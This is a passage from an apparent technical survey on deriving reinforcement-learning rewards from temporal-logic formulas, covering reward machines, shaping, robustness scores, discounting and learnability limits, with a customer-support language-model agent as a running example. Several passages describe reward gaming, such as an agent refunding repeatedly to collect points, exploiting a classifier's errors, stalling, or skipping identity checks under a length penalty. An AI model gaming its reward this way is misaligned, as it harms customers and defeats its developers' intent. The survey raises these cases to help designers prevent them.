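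The product MDP solves this by pairing each state s of the task with the automaton's current state q. When the agent takes action a and the task moves from s to s′, the automaton moves too:

P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition table. A refund leads from (s, q0) to the violation state and from (s, q1) to q2, so a reward on the pairs can distinguish the two cases. The agent needs nothing else from the history, because the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the latest label. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with its history-dependent reward, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on the product. A task with 1,000 states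 becomes one with 4,000, but the training program doesn't have to list them because it only tracks the current pair.

A language model usually has the whole conversation in its input, so its state already shows whether the verification took place. Adding the automaton state then gives the model no new information, though it condenses a long transcript into the one fact that matters for the rules. The automaton state becomes necessary if early messages drop out of the context window.

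### One point for acceptance

The simplest reward is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run ends and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is that the average reward equals the share of runs that satisfy the formula, provided later rewards count as much as earlier ones (the next section covers discounting). The developer also has no weights to tune.

The timing of the reward matters. Camacho and colleagues' general translation gives a reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. This suits a task such as delivering coffee, which is unfinished until the last step, but rules A and B hold from the start. An agent that did nothing for 20 steps would therefore earn 20 points, while one that produced v r n in three steps would earn 2. Giving the reward only at the end removes the incentive to stall, but the agent can still satisfy the rules vacuously.

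For conversations in which the customer is due a refund, the developer can add the requirement F r. This splits q1 into two states, "verified, no refund yet" and "refund settled". Only the second is accepting, so the idle run now fails. But the reward is now sparse: the agent has to verify the customer, issue the refund and send the notice before it gets any reward, and an untrained agent may rarely do all three. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts and GRPO samples eight outputs per prompt, all eight fail in 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

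### Reward machines

A reward machine can give a reward at any transition. For the support agent, the four-state automaton could give 1 for the notice that moves it from q2 to q1 and −1 for entering q3. The run v r n then scores 1, r v n scores −1, and the idle run scores 0, so the good run now scores higher than the idle one. But a second refund followed by a second notice adds another point, so an agent trained on this machine could learn to refund the same customer repeatedly. Camacho and colleagues closed a similar loophole in a task where a robot carries coffee to an office. Their formula lets the robot enter the office with coffee only at the final step, so that it can't collect the reward twice.

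Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines mainly to speed up learning. Most algorithms cannot inspect the reward function, even though someone had to program it. With access to the reward machine, an algorithm can work out what an action would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose a robot reaches the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary learning records only that the robot's actions did not get it coffee. The researchers' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), also stores a copy of the experience in which the robot was already carrying coffee, so it learns how to reach the office too. In the simple setting where the algorithm keeps a table of values, CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

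Camacho and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, QRM, which keeps separate value estimates for each machine state. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, on three simulated environments:

- an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee without stepping on decorations;
- a grid based on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks that involve gathering materials and building objects;
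- a continuous "water world" with ten tasks that involve touching moving coloured balls, sometimes in a set order.

Each task gave a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before. Over 30 runs per method and environment, QRM learned much faster than Q-learning in all three environments. Part of this advantage came from sharing experience across tasks, since the Q-learning agent had to learn each task separately.

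This gain would be hard to carry over to a support agent. CRM relies on the assumption that the task would have unfolded the same way from any machine state, which is true of a robot walking down a corridor. In a conversation, the transcript shows whether the customer was verified, so changing only the machine state would produce an experience that contradicts the transcript. CRM also needs an algorithm that can learn from behaviour its current policy didn't produce, whereas GRPO trains on outputs the model has just written.

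*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combined CRM with another remedy for sparse rewards, hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as if the state it ended in had been the goal. The methods were tested on four tasks with a simulated car in a parking lot, with 20 runs per method. On the hardest task, only the combination learned a successful policy. Relabeling works well when the goal is a position, because a car that parks in the wrong place has still shown how to park there. It is less clear what goal a run could be relabeled with when a support agent forgets a notice.

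### Potential-based shaping

Another way to give feedback before the end is to reward progress. The developer assigns each state a potential Φ, a number that is usually higher for states closer to success, and adds the change in potential to the original reward r:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When one adds up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

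total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so it can't affect which policy is best, but Φ(s_T) can because it depends on how the run ended. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the potential to zero whenever a run terminates, whether it succeeded or failed.

The support agent example shows what happens if the final potential isn't set to zero. In the version that requires a refund, the potential is 0 for an unverified customer, 1 for a verified one, 2 when a notice is owed and 3 when the refund is settled. One policy always issues the refund properly but never sends the notice. Another completes the job in 40% of runs and fails before verification in the rest. Without discounting, the first policy earns 2 per run if the final potential counts. The second earns 0.4 × (1 + 3) = 1.6, where the 1 is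 the reward for completing the job, so training favours the policy that always breaks rule B. With the final potential set to zero, the policies earn 0 and 0.4, so training favours the second.

Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will, calculate the value of each machine state, and use the negative of that value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the coffee task has potentials of −0.9 at the start, −1 once the robot has coffee, and 0 at both possible endings, delivery and a broken decoration. Shaping then adds 0.9 to the discounted return of every policy, so their order stays the same. Even a robot that steps on a decoration at the start gets a bonus of 0.9. One that wanders about without coffee gets 0.09 per step, which with discounting also adds up to 0.9 over an endless run.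 One that fetches coffee at the first step and delivers it at the second gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 without shaping.

Adding this shaping to QRM improved learning substantially in the office and Minecraft grids but not in the water world, the only environment where the researchers used a neural network. Cloete and colleagues point out that a potential based only on the automaton stays constant until the next event, so it can't guide the agent towards that event. This limitation may matter in large environments.

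Shaping has no effect on a language model trained with GRPO if the terminal potential is zero and there is no discounting. It changes every score in a group of outputs by the same amount, and GRPO removes that change when it subtracts the group's average from each score. Shaping can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

### Rewards that adapt during training

Developers can also pay for progress without taking the payment back later, but then they lose the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which this goes wrong. A robot has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Each automaton state has a distance to acceptance, here 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both, and the robot earns a reward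 equal to each reduction in distance. With γ = 0.9, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Basic progress reward | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the blue flag at step 10, then runs out of time | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Takes the orange flag at step 16 and the blue one at step 20 | 0.34 | 13.85 |
| Goes straight to the yellow flag | 0 | 0 |

Under the basic reward, the policy that never finished scored highest because it got its first flag sooner. A variant that also penalised staying in the same automaton state made matters worse. The policy that went straight to the yellow flag scored best, because failing quickly ended the penalties.

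Kwon and colleagues solve this by checking the success rate at regular intervals during training. If it is too low, the program raises the distance of every state that is no closer to acceptance than the best state the current policy reaches. In the example, it adds 100 to these distances, so the final flag becomes worth 101 points instead of 1, and the policy that finishes the task scores far higher. The researchers prove that after a finite number of updates, an optimal policy makes the most progress possible in that environment.

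They tested the method on an office grid, a taxi grid, a water world and a simulated running robot, each in deterministic, noisy and infeasible versions. In the infeasible versions, part of the task was impossible, such as reaching a blocked office. The adaptive rewards generally led to earlier convergence and higher completion rates than reward machines with shaping. The approach has its clearest advantage over a single point for acceptance on infeasible tasks, where the agent could never earn that point. For example, a support agent faces an infeasible task whenever the payments system is down, but it should still verify the customer.

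### Robustness scores

The rewards so far depend on which events occurred. When the propositions come from measurements, a formula can also yield a score, called robustness, for the margin by which the trace satisfies it. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, build this score up from the formula's individual conditions. A condition such as d > 2 scores d − 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over all steps, and "eventually" takes the highest. The trace satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

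Suppose d is a robot's distance from a wall, the rule is "always d above 2", and the trace has d = 5, 3 and 2.5. The margins are 3, 1 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5. If the last distance were 1.5, the robustness would be −0.5. A yes-or-no reward would be 0 whether the robot missed the limit by a centimetre or a metre, whereas robustness is higher for the smaller miss. However, only the worst step counts, so increasing the first distance from 5 to 50 would leave the score at 0.5.

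Li, Vasile and Belta compared robustness with two hand-written rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. One reward took a few fixed values, such as 5 at the goal and −2 at an obstacle. The other was continuous and based on distances, with weights they tuned by search. In the simpler task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. Over four random seeds, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness on the simpler task. On the ordered task, robustness did considerably better than both, and the fixed-value reward produced no useful policy.

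They then trained a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required it to avoid hitting the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until then and open it afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long, or 80 minutes of movement. The robustness reward again led to a much better policy than a hand-tuned reward did. In all these comparisons the researchers measured success by robustness itself, which favours the method trained on it. Still, the ordered task supports their main argument, because its robustness function consists of nested minima and maxima that would be tedious to write by hand, and the formula generates it automatically.

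The policy with the highest average robustness may not be the one that satisfies the formula most often. If one policy always scores 0.5 and another scores 3 in half its runs and −1 in the rest, the second has the higher average (1 against 0.5) but violates the formula half the time. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) rejects average robustness as a training objective for this reason. It presents a reward machine for signal temporal logic, the relative of LTL with time limits, and compares it with robustness rewards on five simulated control tasks.

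One formula required the agent to visit two regions in order and stay within safe limits. Agents trained with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and beat those trained on robustness rewards in every environment except one, where the latter were competitive. A harder formula also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The agents trained on robustness did much worse on it, while those trained with the reward machine remained optimal or nearly optimal. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the robustness-trained agents also had to remember the past through stored observations or a recurrent network instead of an automaton. Comparing the full reward machine with a version that ignored margins and used only yes-or-no conditions is more informative. The yes-or-no version satisfied the formulas about as often, and in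 most cases was worse only in robustness.

Robustness also usually can't be scored until the end of a run, because the final score depends on the whole trace. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a monitor that gives a graded reward at every step. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. For a cart balancing a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole approaches its maximum angle. The monitor stores running minima and maxima in registers, and its size grows only linearly with the size of the formula. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed penalty or zero reward for the rest of the run.

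The researchers compared this monitor with a yes-or-no monitor and with each environment's own hand-written reward in 12 environments. These are the average levels of task completion over training in five of them:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
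| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt (a safety test) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, though several of the gaps were about a percentage point or less. It did worse in Frozen Lake, contrary to the paper's statement that it consistently does at least as well. The researchers say that distance measures ignore obstacles and so can mislead an agent in small grids. The hand-written rewards won in nine environments. The completion measure also favours graded rewards, at least for the cart, where it averages the same two quantities that the monitor rewards.

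Grading therefore helps most where a movement can be nearly right, as in Acrobot. The support agent's events, such as refunds, either happen or don't, so a robustness score for rule A would contain no more information than the verdict. A classifier's confidence that a message clearly explained a refusal could serve as a graded value, though the agent could again learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

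### Policies that take the formula as input

All these methods train a policy for a fixed formula or set of formulas, so a new rule requires new training. Some researchers instead train one policy on many formulas and give it the current formula as an input, so that it can follow formulas it has never seen. DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, compiles a new formula into an automaton and looks for a path through it that leads to acceptance. It converts the path into a sequence of subgoals, each specifying what to reach and what to avoid. For a support agent that owes a customer a refund, the sequence would be "reach v, avoid r", then "reach r", then "reach n". The policy trains on many such sequences, so it should be able to follow any new formula that yields a similar one.

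PlatoLTL, by Cloete and colleagues, adds two components to methods of this type. The first is propositions that take numbers as inputs. For example, a robot arm may have to move a cube to any position in a room. PlatoLTL covers every position with one proposition that takes the coordinates as inputs, instead of thousands of separate propositions, so what the policy learns about one position carries over to others. The second component is potential-based shaping, based on how close the agent is to its current subgoal. This shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the measure of closeness can be rough, such as the distance between gripper and cube when the subgoal is to pick up the cube.

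The PlatoLTL experiments used a walking robot, a pair of drones, a robot arm and a grid world, with ten training runs per method. With the arm, success rates on the individual formulas were near zero without shaping and between 76% and 97% with it. With the drones, success rates reached 84% to 96%. Shaping made little difference with the walking robot or in the grid world, where agents could already find the subgoals by exploring.

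In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) compared six formula-conditioned methods under the same conditions, including StructLTL but not its extension, PlatoLTL. They trained each method ten times and ran every resulting policy 512 times on each test formula. The table gives average success rates on tasks that can be completed in finite time. A dash means the method could not run in that environment.

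| Method | Input to the policy | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the whole formula | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | the next proposition to reach | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | sequence of subgoals | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | automaton with labelled states | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | sequence of logical conditions | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
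| GenZ-LTL | next subgoal, filtered observations | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, unfiltered | next subgoal | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |

GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores depend on a hand-designed filter that removes everything irrelevant to the current subgoal from the agent's observations. Without the filter, its success rate with the robot arm falls from 100% to 45%.

Jackermeier and colleagues also tested whether the policies plan ahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between two one-way conveyor belts at the first step. Both pass the early subgoals, but only one leads to the last. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, which act only on the current subgoal, chose the right belt half the time. The methods that receive the whole task generally kept high success rates even when the deciding subgoal was the 32nd. In a harder test, entering a purple zone removed all the green zones that the agent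 might need later. StructLTL succeeded in 93% of runs and DeepLTL in 84%, but SemLTL reached only 68% despite receiving the whole task.

The researchers also trained the robot arm with more propositions while keeping the test formulas the same, and every method except the filtered GenZ-LTL got worse. GCRL-LTL and the unfiltered GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success by 11 propositions. StructLTL, the best of the general methods up to nine, declined sharply after that. A support agent with a dozen tools would have more than 11 propositions. It might face different difficulties, since the robot policies had to learn from scratch what each proposition looks like in sensor data, while pretraining gives a language model some information about what "refund" means. However, the benchmark includes no language models, and all six methods rely on an error-free labelling function.

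## Checking that the best-scoring policy satisfies the formula

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, but a developer who starts from a formula wants the policy most likely to satisfy it. These can be different policies even when the automaton is correct and the reward looks sensible. The usual cause is the discount factor γ. Researchers have found several fixes, mostly for robots whose runs never end, and have proved that some other fixes are impossible.

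### A reward that favours the wrong route

Suppose a robot has to satisfy F goal ("eventually reach the goal") and gets a reward of 1 on arrival. A long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. A short route takes 2 steps but succeeds only half the time, and otherwise the robot falls into a pit it can't leave. The formula says nothing about speed, so the long route is better. With γ = 0.9, however, the expected rewards are

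long route: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

short route: 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41

A learner that maximises this reward perfectly will take the short route. The long route scores higher only if γ¹⁸ > 0.5, so the discount factor γ must exceed about 0.962. If the long route took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.9965. Someone who knew the map could pick a suitable value, but reinforcement learning is meant for environments whose transition probabilities nobody knows in advance.

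Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a discounted reward chosen without knowing the environment's transition probabilities cannot guarantee that the best-scoring policy is one most likely to satisfy the formula. This holds even for a formula as simple as F goal ("eventually reach the goal"). Their proof gives an agent two actions. In one version of the environment, the first action leads straight to the goal and the second to a non-goal state that the agent never leaves. Any acceptable reward must therefore score the first action higher by some margin.

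Now the probabilities change slightly, so that the first action fails 5% of the time and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving from the waiting room to the goal at each step. The second action is now better because it reaches the goal with certainty, though usually very late. But discounting makes late rewards almost worthless, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the first action scores 0.855 and the second 0.008. For any reward and discount factor, some small enough change of this kind leaves the scores in the wrong order. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a larger reward machine would not help. A similar argument works for safety formulas.

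### Automata for runs that never end

An infinite trace has no final state to check, so a Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The four-state automaton for rules A and B works unchanged as a Büchi automaton. It accepts a run that returns to q1 after every refund and rejects one that stays forever in q2 (notice owed) or q3 (rule A violated).

Formulas such as F G *a* ("from some point on, always *a*") are harder, because a deterministic machine can't identify when that point has come, since *a* may still fail later. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton lets the agent guess instead. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes one with three states. It stays in the first state until the agent chooses to jump to the second, which is accepting, guessing that *a* will hold from then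 on. If *a* ever fails after the jump, the automaton moves permanently to a rejecting state. The jump is an extra action in the product MDP, so the agent can learn when to take it.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the guessing has to be restricted in this way. With an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, the right choice can depend on future events, which are not available to any policy when it chooses.

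They also found errors in an earlier method that used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with some states to visit infinitely often and others to visit only finitely often, and a run has to satisfy at least one pair. The earlier method built a separate reward from each pair. In the counterexample, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. The two adjacent cells are safe and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot can rest or move to one of its two adjacent cells at random. The formula requires the robot to settle in either safe cell and never enter the forbidden one, so moving once and then resting always satisfies it. But each pair covers only one of the safe cells, so a robot that lands in the other gets more reward by moving again, with an even chance of entering the forbidden cell. The resulting policy satisfies the formula only two-thirds of the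 time.

Büchi automata avoid this problem, but the obvious reward of one point per visit to an accepting state creates another. Voloshin and colleagues give an example with two loops. One action leads with certainty to a slow loop, which passes the accepting state every second step. The other leads with a probability of, say, 0.6 to a fast loop, which passes it at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The expected discounted totals are 1/(1 − γ²) for the first action and 0.6/(1 − γ) for the second. At γ = 0.99 these are 50.3 and 60, so the learner chooses the second action despite the risk of a dead end. The first action has the higher total only if γ is below about 0.67, so raising the discount factor, which fixed the long-route example, is the wrong remedy here.

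### Stopping at random and discounting selectively

Hahn and colleagues replace the points with a lottery. Each time the run takes an accepting transition, it stops with probability 1 − ζ and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues, and nothing else earns a reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to stop eventually, however rare they are, so frequency no longer matters. A run with only k accepting transitions can still win by luck, with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). If a is the probability that a policy satisfies the formula, and f is the expected number of accepting transitions before its run settles into its final loop, its score p obeys

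a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

The best-scoring policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula when (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than the gap between the highest and second-highest satisfaction probabilities among policies. For a gap of 0.05 and f = 20, ζ must exceed 0.9975. The gap and f both depend on the unknown environment. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

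Even in that case, learning can fail in practice. The researchers tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states. One model offered a choice between two chains of states. The first had accepting transitions all along it but ended in a rejecting loop, while the second ended in an accepting loop. With a low ζ, the values learned over 20,000 episodes of Q-learning did not distinguish the chains, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula half the time. The estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999, where a run receives its reward after an average of 10,000 accepting transitions. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that such late rewards require long training episodes, and they replace the randomly timed reward with an equivalent form of discounting.

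Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raise another objection to the lottery. Without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck. If every value starts at 1 and the agent can circle among a few states for ever, each state's value simply confirms its neighbour's, and no amount of experience lowers them. Their method therefore discounts every step, at two different rates:

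| | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other state | 0 | γ |

A run that never leaves the accepting states earns a total reward of exactly 1, and one that visits them only b times earns at most 1 − γ_Bᵇ. Both discount factors approach 1, but γ must do so faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0; for example, γ_B could be 0.99 and γ 0.9999. Time spent away from accepting states then reduces the total very little, and in the limit a policy's value equals its probability of satisfying the formula. The proof assumes a finite MDP, but the learner doesn't even need to know which transitions are possible. For discount factors below 1, there is again a threshold above which the best-scoring policy is the right one, and that threshold depends on the transition probabilities.

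Eventual discounting, the method of Voloshin and colleagues, sets the outer factor to exactly 1. Each visit to an accepting state earns 1 and multiplies later rewards by γ, while time between visits costs nothing. Every run that satisfies the formula then earns the same total, 1/(1 − γ). The researchers bound how far the best-scoring policy can fall short of the highest achievable satisfaction probability:

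shortfall ≤ 2 · log(1/γ) · O

O is the largest average number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that go on to violate the formula. With O = 10 and γ = 0.999, the shortfall is at most two percentage points. For F goal, a failing run never reaches an accepting state, so O is 0 and the method is exact. This is consistent with the theorem of Alur and colleagues, which assumes every step is discounted. But nobody knows O in advance for most formulas, and the difficulty with undiscounted loops seems to apply here too.

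Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, suggest the same kind of discounting, with a factor below 1 only where the agent earns a reward. Their automaton can have several sets of accepting states, and a run must visit each set infinitely often. If a robot has to keep patrolling two rooms, each room can have its own set, whereas an ordinary Büchi automaton needs extra states to remember which room is due next. The smaller automata made learning faster. The method also works with continuous states and actions, and the researchers applied it to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known to be hard for reinforcement learning. Under certain assumptions, the learned policy is certified to satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. Since there is generally no proof that training a neural network reaches the optimum,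 the certificate in a game like this is better read as a guarantee about policies that maximize the reward than about the trained network.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such methods as optimising a substitute for the formula that becomes exact only in an unreachable limit. Shao considers the existing methods with guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to set their key parameters. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) tries to address both problems by adding a counter of accepting visits to the product MDP and analysing how to choose the parameters.

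### Translating the formula into an average reward

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. For F goal, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the goal. The long route then averages 1 and the short route 0.5, regardless of their lengths. Alur and colleagues show that such a translation preserves the best policy for every formula of the form "eventually reach" or "always stay within".

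They also prove that it fails for G F b ("infinitely often b") if the reward machine takes only the labels as input. Such a machine must give a higher average reward to a run in which b always holds than to one in which b never holds, and since it has finitely many states, the difference can't be arbitrarily small. A run in which b holds once every m steps also satisfies the formula, but as m grows, its average reward approaches or falls below that of a run without b. The agent will then prefer a gamble that usually leads to constant b and occasionally to no b. For example, the simplest machine, which gives a reward of 1 whenever b holds, gives an average reward of 0.01 to a run with b every hundred steps and an expected average of 0.5 to a coin toss between constant b and no b.

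Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular environment could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can for every LTL formula. Their machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels, so the earlier impossibility result doesn't apply, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

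The reward needs some memory of past events. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays parked has the same long-run average reward as one that was parked from the start. A machine that counts visits can distinguish the two by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

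The general construction looks for groups of states in the product MDP in which the agent can remain forever while visiting every state in the group. A run satisfies the formula if it settles in such a group and keeps passing through an accepting state. The machine fixes one action for each state of a group that contains an accepting state, and gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent follows these actions. Following them takes the agent through the whole group again and again, so it visits the accepting state infinitely often, and the reward per step is the same however rare those visits are. If the machine instead rewarded every step inside the group, the agent might stay in a part of it that has no accepting state.

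Nobody knows at the start which transitions are possible, so the machine records the ones it has seen and recomputes the groups whenever a new one appears. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the two are equal for the best policies. A policy whose average reward is within 1% of the best therefore has a satisfaction probability within 1% of the best.

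The table compares the rewards on the slow loop, which is certain to satisfy the formula, with those on the fast loop, which satisfies it with probability 0.6. Discounted totals are scaled so that the maximum is 1.

| Reward | Slow loop | Fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per accepting visit, γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 per accepting visit, long-run average | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Random stop (Hahn and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
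| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average reward with memory (Le and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The average-reward machine is the only one of these repairs that works for all finite environments without a parameter to tune, but it is very large. A product with four states and two actions has up to 32 transitions, so the machine may have to distinguish 2³² sets of them, about 4.3 billion. If the developer knows which transitions are possible, the machine shrinks to about the size of the automaton. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state.

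Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm. In each round k = 1, 2, 3, …, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, to within an error that shrinks as k grows. From some round onwards, every policy it produces is optimal, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that round.

### What finitely many samples can guarantee

No algorithm can do much better in general. The standard guarantee in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is that after N samples the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough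 to decide whether the formula holds. "a holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but F goal and G ¬trap don't.

The proof uses two environments that look the same at first. In both, the agent waits in a state and has two actions. Each action usually changes nothing, but with a small probability p it moves the agent on. In one environment the first action leads to the goal and the second to a trap, and in the other it is the reverse. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. The chance of seeing no such move in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so a guarantee requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

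N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 1% and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The number grows without limit as p shrinks, even though the environment keeps the same few states. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. They also ran existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, on such environments, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

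Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety formulas and traced it to a lack of robustness. An agent can repeat a perfectly safe action forever, but if the action fails once in 10,000 steps, the agent will almost certainly fail at some point in an endless run. This small difference changes the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0, yet no finite sample can rule out a difference that small. A discounted reward barely changes, so it is learnable but can't replace the formula.

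Developers can avoid the theorem's limits by making stronger assumptions, accepting a weaker guarantee, or restricting the formula. Yang and colleagues mention algorithms that need a known minimum for the transition probabilities, and one that reports the best error bound it could establish, though that bound may be useless. The simplest option is to use a formula with a time limit.

### Goals that no Markov reward can express

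In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked more broadly which goals a reward can express, without using logic. They described a goal as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they found goals that no reward based only on the current state and action can express.

Suppose, for example, that a German-speaking support agent sends a greeting and then a reply, and can address the customer formally ("Sie") or informally ("du"). Either is fine if the agent uses it in both messages. If the state records only which message is due, each message's reward depends only on its own form of address, and the total is the sum of the two rewards. The totals for Sie–Sie and du–du therefore add up to the same amount as those for Sie–du and du–Sie, so the two consistent policies can't both score higher than the two inconsistent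 ones. With s for a formal message, the formula G s ∨ G ¬s states the goal, and a reward machine whose state records the greeting's form of address can reward consistency. Alur and colleagues note that Abel and colleagues kept the MDP fixed, which ruled out this kind of remedy.

Memory isn't always enough to express a goal as a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a single Markov reward can't express most goals in the three classes named in its title. For example, a multi-objective goal might be to maximise the lower of two scores. If three policies score (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the middle one is best, but every weighted sum of the scores ranks one of the others first. Risk-sensitive goals depend on more than the average outcome, as when a developer would accept a lower average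 to avoid rare disasters.

A modal goal concerns what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. LTL can't express such goals either, because a trace records only what the agent did. A formula can include one only if the labelling function can check the possibility at each step, for instance by testing whether a refund is still reversible.

### Language-model runs have a last step

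Much of this difficulty disappears for language models, because their conversations and tool-using runs have a length limit. If a run can't exceed H steps, whether it satisfies any given LTLf formula is determined by step H, so the positive half of the theorem by Yang and colleagues applies. The developer needs neither Büchi automata nor a discount factor close to 1. If each run that satisfies the formula earns a single undiscounted point at the end, the best-scoring policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula, provided the model's input contains the whole conversation.

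However, the length limit becomes part of the goal. With a limit of 15 steps, the long route from the first example scores 0 and the short one 0.5, so the learner is right to take the riskier short route, though the developer may not have meant "eventually" to mean "within 15 steps". A penalty on length has a similar effect to discounting. If each step subtracts c from the score, the routes score 1 − 20c and 0.5 − 2c, and the short one scores higher once c exceeds about 0.028. A developer who wants brief conversations could easily choose a penalty of that size without noticing that it also rewards skipping a slow identity check.

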